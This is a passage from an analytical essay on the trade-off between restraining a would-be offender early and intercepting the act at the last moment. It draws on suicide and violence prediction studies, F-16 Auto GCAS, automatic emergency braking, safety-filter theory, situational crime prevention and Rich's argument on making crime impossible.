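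A forecast can be right about where a storm will go but wrong about how much damage it will do. In 2025 the Center's track forecasts for the Atlantic were better than its recent average, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse, particularly when storms strengthened rapidly (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). Similarly, a forecaster could be right that the arsonist will go to the workshop on Friday without knowing that the former partner now sleeps in the loft.

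Nobody can stop a hurricane offshore, and evacuating a city takes time, so officials have to order an evacuation days before landfall. If they could empty the city in a minute, they could wait until the storm was almost at the beach and would order very few needless evacuations. A superintelligence able to intervene at the workshop door would be in much the same position. For a slower interceptor, a shorter response time can substitute for better prediction. Moving a police patrol from six minutes away to one minute away lets the officers wait for better evidence, even if the forecast doesn't improve.

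### When waiting costs less

A simple rule covers the choice between early restraint and interception for one person and one threatened act. Let p be the chance that the person will begin the act if nobody steps in earlier, and H the harm if it succeeds. Early restraint works with probability s_e and interception with probability s_l. Early restraint imposes a burden c_e, including the person's loss of freedom, even if he would never have acted. Interception imposes a burden c_l, but only if the act begins.

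The expected cost of early restraint is

c_e + p × (1 − s_e) × H

and the expected cost of waiting is

p × [c_l + (1 − s_l) × H].

Subtracting p × (1 − s_e) × H from both shows that waiting is better when

p × [c_l + (s_e − s_l) × H] < c_e.

The left side is the chance that the act ever begins, multiplied by the sum of the burden of stepping in later and the extra harm that occurs because later intervention is less reliable. The right side is the burden of early restraint, mostly lost freedom.

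Suppose the arsonist has a one in ten chance of going through with his plan. The fire would do 1,000 units of harm, detaining him until Saturday counts as 10 units of harm, and knocking the match from his hand counts as 5. Detention works 99 times in 100. If the interceptor at the door works 95 times in 100, the left side is 0.1 × (5 + 0.04 × 1,000) = 4.5, which is less than 10, so waiting is better. If the interceptor works only 80 times in 100, the left side rises to 19.5 and early restraint is better. The table gives these results and four others, with c_e = 10 and c_l = 5 throughout.

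| Case | p | H | s_e | s_l | Left side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arson, reliable interceptor | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 4.5 | Wait |
| Arson, weaker interceptor | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 19.5 | Act early |
| Catastrophe | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 99.5 | Act early |
| Very unlikely catastrophe | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | Wait |
| Certain arson | 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 45 | Act early |
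| Certain arson, equally reliable interceptor | 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5 | Wait |

For catastrophes, a tiny loss of reliability outweighs the freedom that waiting preserves. In the arson case, waiting is better as long as the interceptor works at least 89.5 per cent of the time, which is 9.5 percentage points less often than detention. When the harm is a thousand times greater, that margin is a thousand times smaller, and an interceptor that fails just one more time per thousand attempts than detention is not good enough. The margin shrinks because detention takes the same two days from a man whether he is planning a fire or an epidemic, so the benefit of waiting does not grow with the harm.

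This result also depends on p, the chance that the person will act. With the catastrophe figures, early restraint is better only if p is above about 1 per cent. Below that, it is better under the rule to leave him alone until he begins, even though a million units of harm are at stake. Restraining everyone with a remote chance of causing a catastrophe would take away more freedom than the extra safety is worth, at least with these figures.

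As p approaches 1, the argument from uncertainty disappears. When p is 0.1, nine out of ten men detained would never have started a fire, and that share falls to zero when p is 1. Waiting is still the better choice in the last row of the table, but only because knocking away a match is half the burden of two days in a cell. If the two were equally burdensome and equally effective, the rule would favour neither, and the only reason left to wait would be respect for the man's choice, the central issue in the prepunishment debate.

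The rule doesn't specify how to weigh lost liberty against lives saved. If waiting adds a one in a thousand chance that the former partner dies, detention saves one life for every thousand men detained, and those men together lose about five and a half years of liberty. Anyone who thinks that a man who has not yet done wrong has a right to his liberty, whatever the totals, will reject this way of deciding.

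### Acting in the middle of the week

On Monday, an interceptor can also choose to watch the man and decide again later, instead of detaining him at once or committing to wait until Friday. Suppose that one in five men in his position buys petrol by Thursday, that half of those who buy it start a fire, and that nobody starts one without it. As of Monday, the chance that he will start a fire is still one in ten.

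With the reliable interceptor in the table's first row, detaining him on Monday has an expected loss of 11, with 10 from the detention and 1 from the fires that happen anyway. Waiting until Friday has an expected loss of 5.5. Detaining him on Thursday only if he buys petrol reduces it to 3, assuming that detention works as well then as on Monday. Four men in five are never detained, and the police still act while their most reliable method is available. The option value of deciding on Thursday instead of Monday is therefore 8.

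An interceptor that might fail to stop him at the door may therefore do best to step in partway through the week, once the evidence is strong enough, which in this example means when the chance of a fire passes about 22 per cent. If stopping him at the door is as reliable as detention, the loss from waiting until Friday is only 1.5, and there is no reason to detain him when he buys petrol.

### Mistaking the start of the act

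The rule assumes that the interceptor always recognises the start of the act. If the interceptor doesn't notice the man pouring petrol, the workshop burns, so missed starts lower s_l. It might also knock him down when he has only come to put a letter through the door, and he would suffer for nothing. If f is the chance that it intervenes against someone who would not have acted, such false alarms add (1 − p) × f × c_l to the left side of the rule.

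False alarms hardly matter if the interceptor is gentle. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent raises the left side in the first row of the table from 4.5 to about 4.7. But if the interceptor can stop the man only by breaking his arm, a harm of 50, the left side is 9 without false alarms, and waiting is still slightly better. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises it to 11.25, which makes early restraint better.

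An interceptor can often miss fewer real attacks by reacting to weaker signs, but it then raises more false alarms. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the harm would be catastrophic and the interception is mild. In the catastrophe row, suppose that reacting sooner raises the interceptor's reliability from 0.999 to 0.9999 and produces false alarms 5 per cent of the time. The left side falls from 99.5 to about 9.7, which makes waiting slightly better than early restraint.

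### How well people can predict suicide and violence

Applying the rule requires an estimate of p. Researchers who test prediction tools measure something close to it, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to act. This can be lower than p because getting help after being flagged stops some people from acting. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who acts than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.

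Franklin and colleagues (2017) pooled 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, as *Recent advances in understanding and managing self-harm in adolescents* recounts. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the machine learning tools missed 55 per cent of those who died by suicide. Only 6 per cent of the people they flagged died by suicide, and the corresponding figure for self-harm that needed hospital treatment was 17 per cent. The review concluded that the new tools were no better than the old questionnaires.

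These percentages are low largely because suicide is rare. A tool's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is to flag someone who goes on to act than someone who doesn't. The tools in the review averaged between about 6 and 10. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a tool with a ratio of 10 would be correct for about one in every thousand people it flagged. Among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves, it would be correct for about 17 per cent of those it flagged for suicide and 66 per cent of those it flagged for further self-harm.

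A shorter horizon can make prediction harder, because fewer people act within it. Spittal and colleagues give the example of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, of whom about 6.5 per cent harm themselves within a year but only 2.1 per cent within four weeks. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice as good as the average tool, would be correct for about 58 per cent of the people it flagged for the year but only 30 per cent of those it flagged for the four weeks. A forecaster can become more confident as the date nears only if it gets new evidence strong enough to make up for the narrower window.

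Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. Of 167 models, they identified five that performed well in tests on new groups of people, although nearly all the studies they reviewed had a high risk of bias. The two reviews are easier to reconcile if we consider what the predictions are used for. A tool can rank patients well enough to help decide who should see a specialist first and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. That error rate may be acceptable for offering an appointment, but it makes the tool a poor basis for detaining someone.

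Some evidence suggests that recent information helps predict suicidal thoughts. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (2026) describes a study that surveyed young adults twice a day. Its models predicted suicidal thoughts well in the short term, with an AUC of about 0.80, but only moderately well three and eight months later. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) captured the phone screens of adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour every five seconds for four weeks. Their best model used the previous two hours of screenshots to predict whether a person would report suicidal thoughts, with an AUC of 0.83. It did about as well as chance on people whose data it had not been trained on. The study also predicted thoughts rather than acts, and no participant reported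 a suicide attempt during it.

Tests of violence prediction don't show that accuracy steadily improves at shorter horizons. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, studied patients released from court-ordered psychiatric care in Sweden. An existing tool predicted violent crime over the next one or two years with an AUC of about 0.7, and an updated version reached 0.77 on the data used to build it. If clinicians flagged everyone with at least a 20 per cent two-year risk on the updated tool, they would flag 46 per cent of those who reoffended and 14 per cent of those who did not.

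Many institutions predict violence over the next 24 hours with the Brøset Violence Checklist, on which staff record six signs such as irritability, confusion and threats. It has done well in psychiatric wards, with a pooled AUC of 0.826. But *Predictive Validity of the Brøset Violence Checklist in a Secured Institution* (Hvidhjelm and Holst, 2025) examined 153,262 checks on offenders with intellectual disabilities in Denmark and found an AUC of only 0.61. Violence followed within a day 4.9 per cent of the time when residents showed at least one sign, and 24.8 per cent of the time when they showed all six. However, fewer than one in twenty violent incidents followed a check that recorded all six signs.

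Some of those alarms may look false because staff acted on them. The staff were trained to calm residents who scored highly, and a resident they calmed would count as a wrong prediction. Calming residents can't explain the missed cases, though. At a hospital described in *Aligning Assessment With Intervention* (2026), 40 of 107 recorded injuries to staff came after the patient had scored zero.

Rare events would be hard to predict even for a superintelligence that knew far more about a person than a nurse with a checklist. To be right about 95 of every 100 people it flagged, it would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 930 in a group where 2 per cent will act, and about 190,000 in a group where one in 10,000 will. Evidence that strong may not exist days before the act, when many people with similar grudges have made no plans. A man pouring petrol over a door at night might supply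 it, because hardly anyone does that without meaning to start a fire. The largest gain in confidence may therefore come only when the act begins.

Poor prediction matters much less when the early step is cheap and does no harm. Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals stop sorting self-harm patients by predicted risk and offer all of them an assessment of their needs and effective aftercare. The same reasoning favours sending the mediator on Tuesday. With the figures in the table's first row and the interceptor standing by, each percentage point by which she lowers the chance of an attack saves 0.55 units. If her visit costs one unit, it is worth making if it lowers that chance from 10 per cent to 8 per cent.

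## Machines that take over at the last safe moment

Engineers already build machines that leave a person in control until the last safe moment and then take over. One of the best tested is the automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force has used in its F-16 fighter jets since 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's publication *Auto GCAS*, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. This happens when pilots black out in tight turns, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. An alarm can't help an unconscious pilot, so the system steers the aircraft out of danger itself.

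### Pulling up an F-16

Auto GCAS continuously simulates the path the jet would take if a recovery started now, allowing for the fuel it has burned, the weight and drag of its weapons, and the system's own processing delays. It compares that path with a stored map of ground elevations. As long as the path clears the ground, a later recovery is still possible and the system does nothing. Air Force Reserve Command explains that as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the jet is clear. The pilot then gets control back.

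The delay also provides evidence about the pilot's condition. According to Aviation Today (2018), a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would have reacted by then. A pilot who dives towards a target may be doing his job, but if he is still diving when only an immediate 5 g pull will save him, he has almost certainly blacked out or become disoriented.

An F-16 climbs so well that it needs only one escape manoeuvre. Slower aircraft need at least three, according to *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, in which the FAA VAIL Project introduces an effort to build open-source versions of the system. These aircraft can climb straight ahead, or turn left or right while climbing. Having several escape manoeuvres lets the system wait longer, because it need not act until the last one is about to become impossible.

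The FAA VAIL Project ranks the design rules for such a system:

1. Do no harm. If the system can't verify what its sensors are reporting, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. The system stays out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

Preventing crashes is the system's purpose, but it ranks last in priority. According to the project, pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then can't save anyone. Needless pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot.

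The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, which a Lockheed Martin executive gave in December 2026 (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The F-16 figure was already 12 in April 2022, when The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) added three F-22 stealth fighters. Lockheed Martin considers only one of those three a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. To count a save, somebody has to judge that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is easier when the pilot was unconscious. That happened in two incidents over Nevada, where the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to finish it.

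Crash records don't depend on that judgement. The FAA VAIL Project says F-16s had no crashes of this kind in the eight years after the system was installed. Before that, the developers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.

### Braking and steering

Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in cars. It restricts nobody until a crash is close, unlike a device that stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Sensors measure the gap to whatever is ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 30 metres away has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

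The last moment to brake depends on speed. If the brakes can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, a car at 36 km/h must start braking about 0.6 seconds before it would hit the lorry, and a car at 108 km/h about 1.9 seconds before. The last moment to steer is about 0.8 seconds before impact at either speed, if the car has to move two metres sideways and its tyres can provide a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared.

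At 108 km/h, there is about a second in which the driver can no longer stop in time but can still swerve. A system that brakes 1.9 seconds before impact overrides drivers who were about to change lanes. If it waits until 0.8 seconds, they can still make that choice, but braking can only reduce the impact speed from 108 km/h to about 81 km/h. This is the same dilemma as the police patrol's, because the last safe moment to brake comes before the driver has made a final decision.

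In 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which pools data from carmakers and the US government, estimated that emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. It estimated that braking for pedestrians and cyclists cut crashes with them by only 9 per cent. These results fall well short of the F-16's record. One likely reason is that pedestrians, unlike mapped mountains, can move into the vehicle's path without warning.

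Automatic emergency braking also sometimes activates when nothing is in the way. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of this. On a motorway, a false activation can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

In May 2024 the regulator issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. It also requires tests that the brakes don't activate falsely, such as when a car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. But *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported in April that lawsuits and a freeze by the Trump administration had left it unclear whether, when and in what form the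 rule would take effect.

### The edge of the safe set

Control engineers have a general theory of machines like these. A safety filter sits between an operator and a vehicle and replaces the operator's commands when they would lead to disaster. The least restrictive kind lets the operator's commands through for as long as safety can still be guaranteed. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

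The state x is the list of numbers needed to predict what the vehicle can do next. For a car approaching a wall, these are its distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v. The failure set contains every state that must never occur, which here means any state in which the car has gone through the wall. The safe set contains every state from which some available sequence of controls avoids failure forever. A car ten metres from the wall at 72 km/h has not hit anything, but it is already outside the safe set because its brakes cannot stop it in time.

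A value function V marks the edge of the safe set. Let l(x) be the distance from failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. Then

V(x) = the largest value, over all possible controls, of the smallest l(x) along the resulting path.

In other words, V is how close the vehicle comes to disaster if the filter takes over now and does the best it can. If V is negative, disaster is unavoidable. The filter follows a simple rule:

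- if V(x) > 0, obey the operator;
- if V(x) ≤ 0, apply the control that keeps V as high as possible.

For the car, the best control is full braking. With a maximum deceleration of a, it stops in v²/(2a) metres, so

V = d − v²/(2a).

Suppose a = 8 metres per second squared and the car is 40 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second. Its stopping distance is 25 metres, so V is 15 and the driver may do anything. If he holds that speed, V reaches zero after three-quarters of a second. The filter then brakes fully, and the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

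The filter requires only information about what the car can do, not a forecast of what the driver will do. A similar interceptor at the workshop could track whether it could still put out a fire, without estimating how likely the man is to start one. This avoids much of the difficulty of predicting violence, though the interceptor still has to be at the right door.

Waiting until the edge makes the intervention harsh, because by then only full braking is enough. Another kind of filter, based on a control barrier function, limits how fast the operator can approach the edge. One version lets V fall by no more than its current value per second. With V at 15, the car must already be slowing by at least 2 metres per second squared, and that minimum rises to the full 8 at the edge. This filter interferes sooner but more gently. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability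 Analysis* (2023) describes a filter that waits until the edge and then chooses the safe action closest to what the operator was trying to do. A superintelligence would have the same choice with the arsonist. It could speak to him as he gets out of his car, or wait and seize his wrist at the door.

### When the model is uncertain

The calculation assumes that the filter has accurate information about how well the brakes work. If the road might be wet, the filter has to use the worst braking in its assumed range. The table shows how far from the wall it must take over.

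| Worst braking considered possible | At 36 km/h | At 72 km/h | At 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (dry) | 6 m | 25 m | 56 m |
| 5 m/s² (wet) | 10 m | 40 m | 90 m |
| 2 m/s² (icy) | 25 m | 100 m | 225 m |

At 72 km/h, a filter that allows for ice takes control from the driver 75 metres sooner than necessary if the road turns out to be dry. The driver has less freedom because the road's condition was uncertain, even though he has done nothing different. Similarly, if an interceptor's foam might not work on petrol, the interceptor has to stop the arsonist earlier, however well it can predict what he will do.

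A computer can also intervene too late because it checks the state at intervals, and the car can cross the edge between checks. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a small robot driving through obstacles under a controller that ignored them. With checks every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, a filter that waited for the theoretical edge kept the robot safe in only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs. When Borquez moved the edge outwards, assuming that the operator would do the most dangerous thing possible until the next check, the robot stayed safe in 67 to 86 of every 100 runs. Some runs still failed because the rest of the calculation assumed that the filter could adjust the controls continuously.

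Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h on a dry road, the filter checks every tenth of a second, and the driver can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared. In the worst case he accelerates until the next check. This moves the edge only from 25 metres to about 28, because the car's speed and position change little in a tenth of a second.

### A snack packet and a gun

AI weapon detection resembles a last-moment system but has a different task, which is to search security camera footage for objects that look like guns and alert staff. In October 2025, a system made by Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a crumpled crisp packet. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

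The school district's security staff had already reviewed the false alert and cancelled it. The principal did not know about the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended by passing the image to people for checking.

As with predicting suicide, most alarms for a rare event can be false even if the detector is very accurate. Suppose a district's cameras see 50,000 students a day, the software wrongly flags one in 50,000, and one student a year actually carries a gun into view. Over 180 school days, staff would receive about 180 false alarms for one real gun. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A needless pull-up disturbs a pilot for a few seconds, but armed officers responding to a false gun alarm could shoot a student.

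Even a correct alert would not show what the person intends to do either. A student with a gun in his hand might be about to shoot or showing it to a friend. Auto GCAS does not need information about intent, because a jet on course for a hillside will hit it whatever the pilot intends. An alert about a gun may also come well before any attack, so police who respond to it are often using early restraint.

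### Mistakes and plans

A pilot who blacks out would want the jet to pull up, but the arsonist wants the fire to start, so some of the engineers' reasons for holding back are weaker in his case. Annoyed pilots might switch off an intrusive system, and Lockheed Martin gives them an override, but nobody would give the arsonist an off switch. Ranking non-interference above rescue is also easier to defend when the person left free bears most of the risk, as the pilot does if Auto GCAS wrongly holds back. If the interceptor at the workshop makes the same mistake, the man in the loft may die, and he gained nothing from the arsonist's freedom.

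Wang and colleagues describe filters that treat uncertainty as an adversary who always makes the worst available move and calculate which states are safe even then. But engineers must specify the adversary's moves in advance. They can set a limit on the strength of a gust of wind or how sharply a car turns, but listing everything a determined person might try is much harder. If the arsonist knows that something will knock the match from his hand, he can hide a timer in the workshop days earlier or throw a burning bottle from the street. Allowing for every such method shrinks the set of safe states, as allowing for ice does, and could move the last safe moment back to Thursday or earlier. A superintelligence might be able to counter each method at the last moment, but the record of Auto GCAS is not evidence that it could.

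An opponent can also learn when the interceptor will act. If it reacts only when petrol touches the door, an arsonist can rehearse every earlier step night after night and look for a weakness. Terrain doesn't adapt to the F-16, so a long run of successful pull-ups is better evidence that the next one will work than a long run of failed arson attempts would be that the next arsonist will fail.

Aviation combines early prevention with last-moment rescue, even without opponents. To keep aircraft from hitting each other, flight planners assign eastbound and westbound traffic to different altitudes. Air traffic controllers separate aircraft that still come too close, and collision avoidance systems handle the few conflicts that remain. The altitude rule places little burden on pilots, and nobody has to predict which of them would otherwise have crashed. A fence around the workshop would work in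 much the same way.

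## Situational crime prevention and acts made impossible

Criminologists use the term situational crime prevention for measures like that fence, which reduce crime by changing the opportunity for it rather than the offender. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, argues that most criminologists have confused explaining crime with explaining criminals. A crime needs a willing offender, but it also needs a suitable, unguarded target.

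Clarke traces situational crime prevention to British government research on young offenders in hostels and training schools. Whether a boy ran away or offended again while he lived there seemed to depend more on how the staff ran the place than on his personality or background. If that is right, a forecast that a man has a one in ten chance of starting a fire holds only for the surroundings the forecaster assumed, and a locked gate might lower the chance to one in twenty.

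In 1997, situational crime prevention had four families of technique. Criminologists later added a fifth, reducing provocation. Freilich and Newman (2015) describe it in *Transforming Piecemeal Social Engineering into "Grand" Crime Prevention Policy* as removing cues that make people more inclined to offend. The list now has 25 techniques.

| Family | Everyday example | In the arson case |
|---|---|---|
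| Increase the effort | A steering lock | A fence around the workshop |
| Increase the risk | Cameras in a car park | A lamp and a camera above the door |
| Reduce the reward | A car radio the owner can take indoors | Cladding that a match can't ignite |
| Reduce provocation | Bar staff trained to calm arguments | The former partner takes down a sign with both men's names on it |
| Remove excuses | A clear list of rules at the entrance | A notice that someone sleeps upstairs |

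These measures all prevent harm early without restraining any individual. A fence keeps everyone out of a yard they had no right to enter and leaves the arsonist free to go anywhere else, whereas a petrol station that refuses to serve him singles him out.

The success of such measures therefore supports only part of the case for waiting. It shows that people can prevent crimes without identifying and restraining likely offenders, but it does not show that an interceptor can safely do nothing until Friday night. Some of these measures are installed early but, like interception, take effect only at the last moment. A steering lock, for example, affects no one until a thief tries to turn the wheel.

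### Stolen cars

Some of the clearest evidence comes from car theft. West Germany required steering locks on new cars in the early 1960s and soon extended the rule to older ones, and thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971, and Home Office researchers found that thieves there turned to older cars.

Engine immobilisers, which came later, stop the engine from starting unless a chip in the key matches one in the car. By 2015 they were standard on 96 per cent of other manufacturers' model lines in the United States but on only 26 per cent of Hyundai's and Kia's, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), an analysis of insurance claims. Yet until 2020, while few people knew about the opportunity, thieves stole from the two brands about as often as from the average car.

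Then videos showing how to steal the cars spread on TikTok and other social media. Thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose by more than 1,000 per cent between early 2020 and the first half of 2023, according to KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia's new anti-theft software*. At the peak, owners of the most vulnerable cars made more than 37 theft claims a year per 1,000 insured cars, compared with fewer than three for all makes.

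In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software update. Once the driver has locked an updated car with the key fob, it starts only with the key in the ignition. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared 2023 and 2024 claims for cars with and without the update, adjusting for differences such as model, location and the driver's age. Updated cars had 46 per cent fewer theft claims and 52 per cent fewer claims for theft of the whole car. They also had 50 per cent more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that the car wouldn't start. Like an interception that comes late, the update prevented many thefts but not the damage done in attempting them.

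The comparison was not a randomised trial, so owners who got the update may also have parked more carefully, which would exaggerate its effect. Thefts of cars without the update fell too. By December 2024, theft claims for eligible Hyundais were 71 per cent below their peak, although only 41 per cent of those cars had the update. If thefts of the others had stayed at the peak rate, a 46 per cent reduction among updated cars would have lowered the total by only about 19 per cent. News of the update may have deterred thieves from both brands, or the craze may already have been fading.

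### Where blocked crime goes

Criminologists call it displacement when an obstacle moves an offence to another place, time, target or method, as when British thieves switched to older cars. The opposite, diffusion of benefits, happens when a measure also protects nearby targets that don't have it. For example, the update may have protected cars that never received it.

Freilich and Newman cite a review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) of 102 evaluations of situational measures. In the 574 instances where the reviewers could look for these effects, they found that crime had moved (displacement) in 26 per cent and that the benefits had spread (diffusion) in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies that allowed a full comparison, the measures tended to prevent more crime than they moved to nearby areas. But evaluators usually look in neighbouring areas, and may miss offenders who change their methods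 or travel across town.

Blocking one crime doesn't always lead people to commit another, partly because they have moral limits. Clarke points out that many people would steal small items from an employer, but few would mug an old woman. Locking an office's stationery cupboard is therefore unlikely to lead to muggings.

The arsonist differs from most car thieves because he wants to hurt one particular man. A thief who can't start a Kia can take another car or go home, but the arsonist has no substitute for his former partner, though he could burn the partner's van instead. Clarke argues that even enraged or determined offenders take some account of risk and difficulty, and he credits baggage screening with almost ending aircraft hijackings. But hijackers need an aircraft, and almost every route to one passes through an airport, whereas the arsonist can approach the workshop from several sides.

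Halving a crime such as car theft across a city would be a great success, but the same reduction can still leave one person in danger. If the chance of a fire were halved, the man in the loft would still have a one in twenty chance of being attacked, so somebody would still have to watch the door.

### From "shouldn't" to "can't"

A steering lock makes theft harder and a camera makes it riskier, so both give a potential thief reasons to decide against it. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich distinguishes such controls, which signal that people "shouldn't" commit a crime, from what he calls impossibility structures, which mean that they "can't". Drivers who run a red light in front of a camera are punished, but they can still choose to run it. A device that brakes the car at every red light removes that choice.

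Rich defines an impossibility structure as a government-mandated measure that aims to make a crime practically impossible and applies to everyone, without any finding that a particular person is dangerous. When a court orders a convicted drunk driver to fit a breath-testing lock, the conviction justifies the burden, but a government that requires the same lock in every new car needs some other justification.

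A superintelligence that a government used to stop every arson at the last moment would fit this definition. Unlike most situational measures, it would not try to influence the arsonist's decision. It would also avoid the displacement seen in Britain, because it would cover every target and leave no easier victim. An offender could still change his method or commit a different crime.

Rich lists benefits beyond preventing the harm itself. Police, courts and prisons save money, and would-be offenders and their families avoid the damage of a prison sentence. Officers no longer have to choose whom to stop, so they have fewer chances to discriminate by race and they search fewer innocent people. If nobody commits a particular crime for long enough, people may also come to see it as something that simply isn't done.

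His list of drawbacks is longer. Nobody has a legal right to commit crimes, but laws often prohibit harmless acts along with harmful ones. A speed limit prohibits some safe driving, and citizens may accept it only because the police enforce it loosely. Enforcing it perfectly would needlessly prevent more of that driving. A structure also has to distinguish crimes from similar lawful acts, so it collects information about people who stop just short of breaking the law. The few offenders who get past it may be the most dangerous, at a time when the police have moved their attention elsewhere.

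Punishment also teaches people that a crime is wrong. The better a structure works, the fewer offenders there are to punish and the weaker this lesson becomes. Courts could still punish failed attempts, but Rich explains why that becomes harder once everybody knows about the structure. Someone who isn't sure whether an act is legal may try it, trusting the structure to stop her if it isn't. A driver who has had two glasses of wine could try to start the car to find out whether she is allowed to drive. This matters less for arson, since people already know it is illegal. But a man who knew the match would never catch might still pour petrol over a door as a threat or a bitter gesture, and a court would find it harder to tell what he had intended.

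### Laws that ought to be broken

Breaking the law sometimes does good. Rich cites a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters a forbidden port in a storm. Prosecutors usually leave such people alone, or courts excuse them because they chose the lesser evil. A structure that blocks the act stops these people too, before a prosecutor or court can consider their reasons. Designers can add an exception for emergencies, but people will abuse it.

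Protesters also need to be able to break the law. American civil rights activists held sit-ins that the authorities treated as trespass, and opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards. Richard and Mildred Loving got Virginia's ban on interracial marriage overturned by appealing their convictions for breaking it. If the state had made their marriage impossible, they would have had no convictions to appeal.

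Perfect prevention can also stifle debate about a bad law. A trial happens in public, where people can see what the law does to a defendant and object. A blocked act may attract no attention, and Rich warns that people may not realise the government has removed one of their options. The law can then stay the same long after most people have stopped agreeing with it.

A superintelligence could handle emergencies better than a simple device because it could distinguish between a man burning a firebreak to save a village and a man burning down a workshop. Protest is harder to handle. Officials who supported segregation thought they were preventing wrongdoing, and an interceptor that followed their instructions would have removed the protesters from the lunch counters. Limiting interception to serious violence would avoid most of this problem, since sit-ins and forbidden marriages would remain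 possible, and few people think society benefits from letting anyone burn a sleeping man.

### Cars that detect alcohol

Rich tests these arguments on cars that measure the driver's blood alcohol and won't move if it is over the legal limit. American engineers have been developing two kinds of sensor since 2008, one for the driver's breath and one for the skin. Drivers wouldn't have to blow into a tube, as they do with court-ordered breath-testing locks. Those locks have blocked more than 5.7 million attempts to start a car since 2006, including 336,000 in 2025, according to a campaign group's count reported in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026). The number of drunken journeys prevented is probably smaller, since a driver can try several times or borrow another car.

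The sensor counts as interception if the harm is drunk driving itself, because it blocks the act as it begins. If the harm is a crash, the sensor is early prevention, and it limits what people may do with their own cars, often on nights when they would have got home safely. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent, but it can't prevent every crash.

Many of the drawbacks look small in this case. Hardly anyone thinks that drunk driving is a form of protest, and the police could still punish people who drove on other drugs. Rich considers a husband over the limit whose wife is in labour, but doubts that an emergency override would help, because drunk people are poor judges of an emergency. A hearing before each refusal would defeat the purpose, so he recommends that the car keep a record that a wrongly stopped driver can use to seek a remedy afterwards. Last-moment interception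 would also have to leave any hearing until afterwards, because there is no time for one while a match is falling, whereas a judge can hear the arsonist's side before the police detain him on Thursday.

Errors are a bigger problem. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates in its report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), that even a system that was right 99.9 per cent of the time could make millions or tens of millions of mistakes a year. The true figure could be higher, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and one error per thousand trips would be about 227 million errors. The regulator also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. With those numbers, only about 36 per cent of the drivers the system stopped would be drunk. The real share would depend on which drivers the system misjudged, since a sensor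 is more likely to be wrong about someone near the limit than someone who has drunk nothing.

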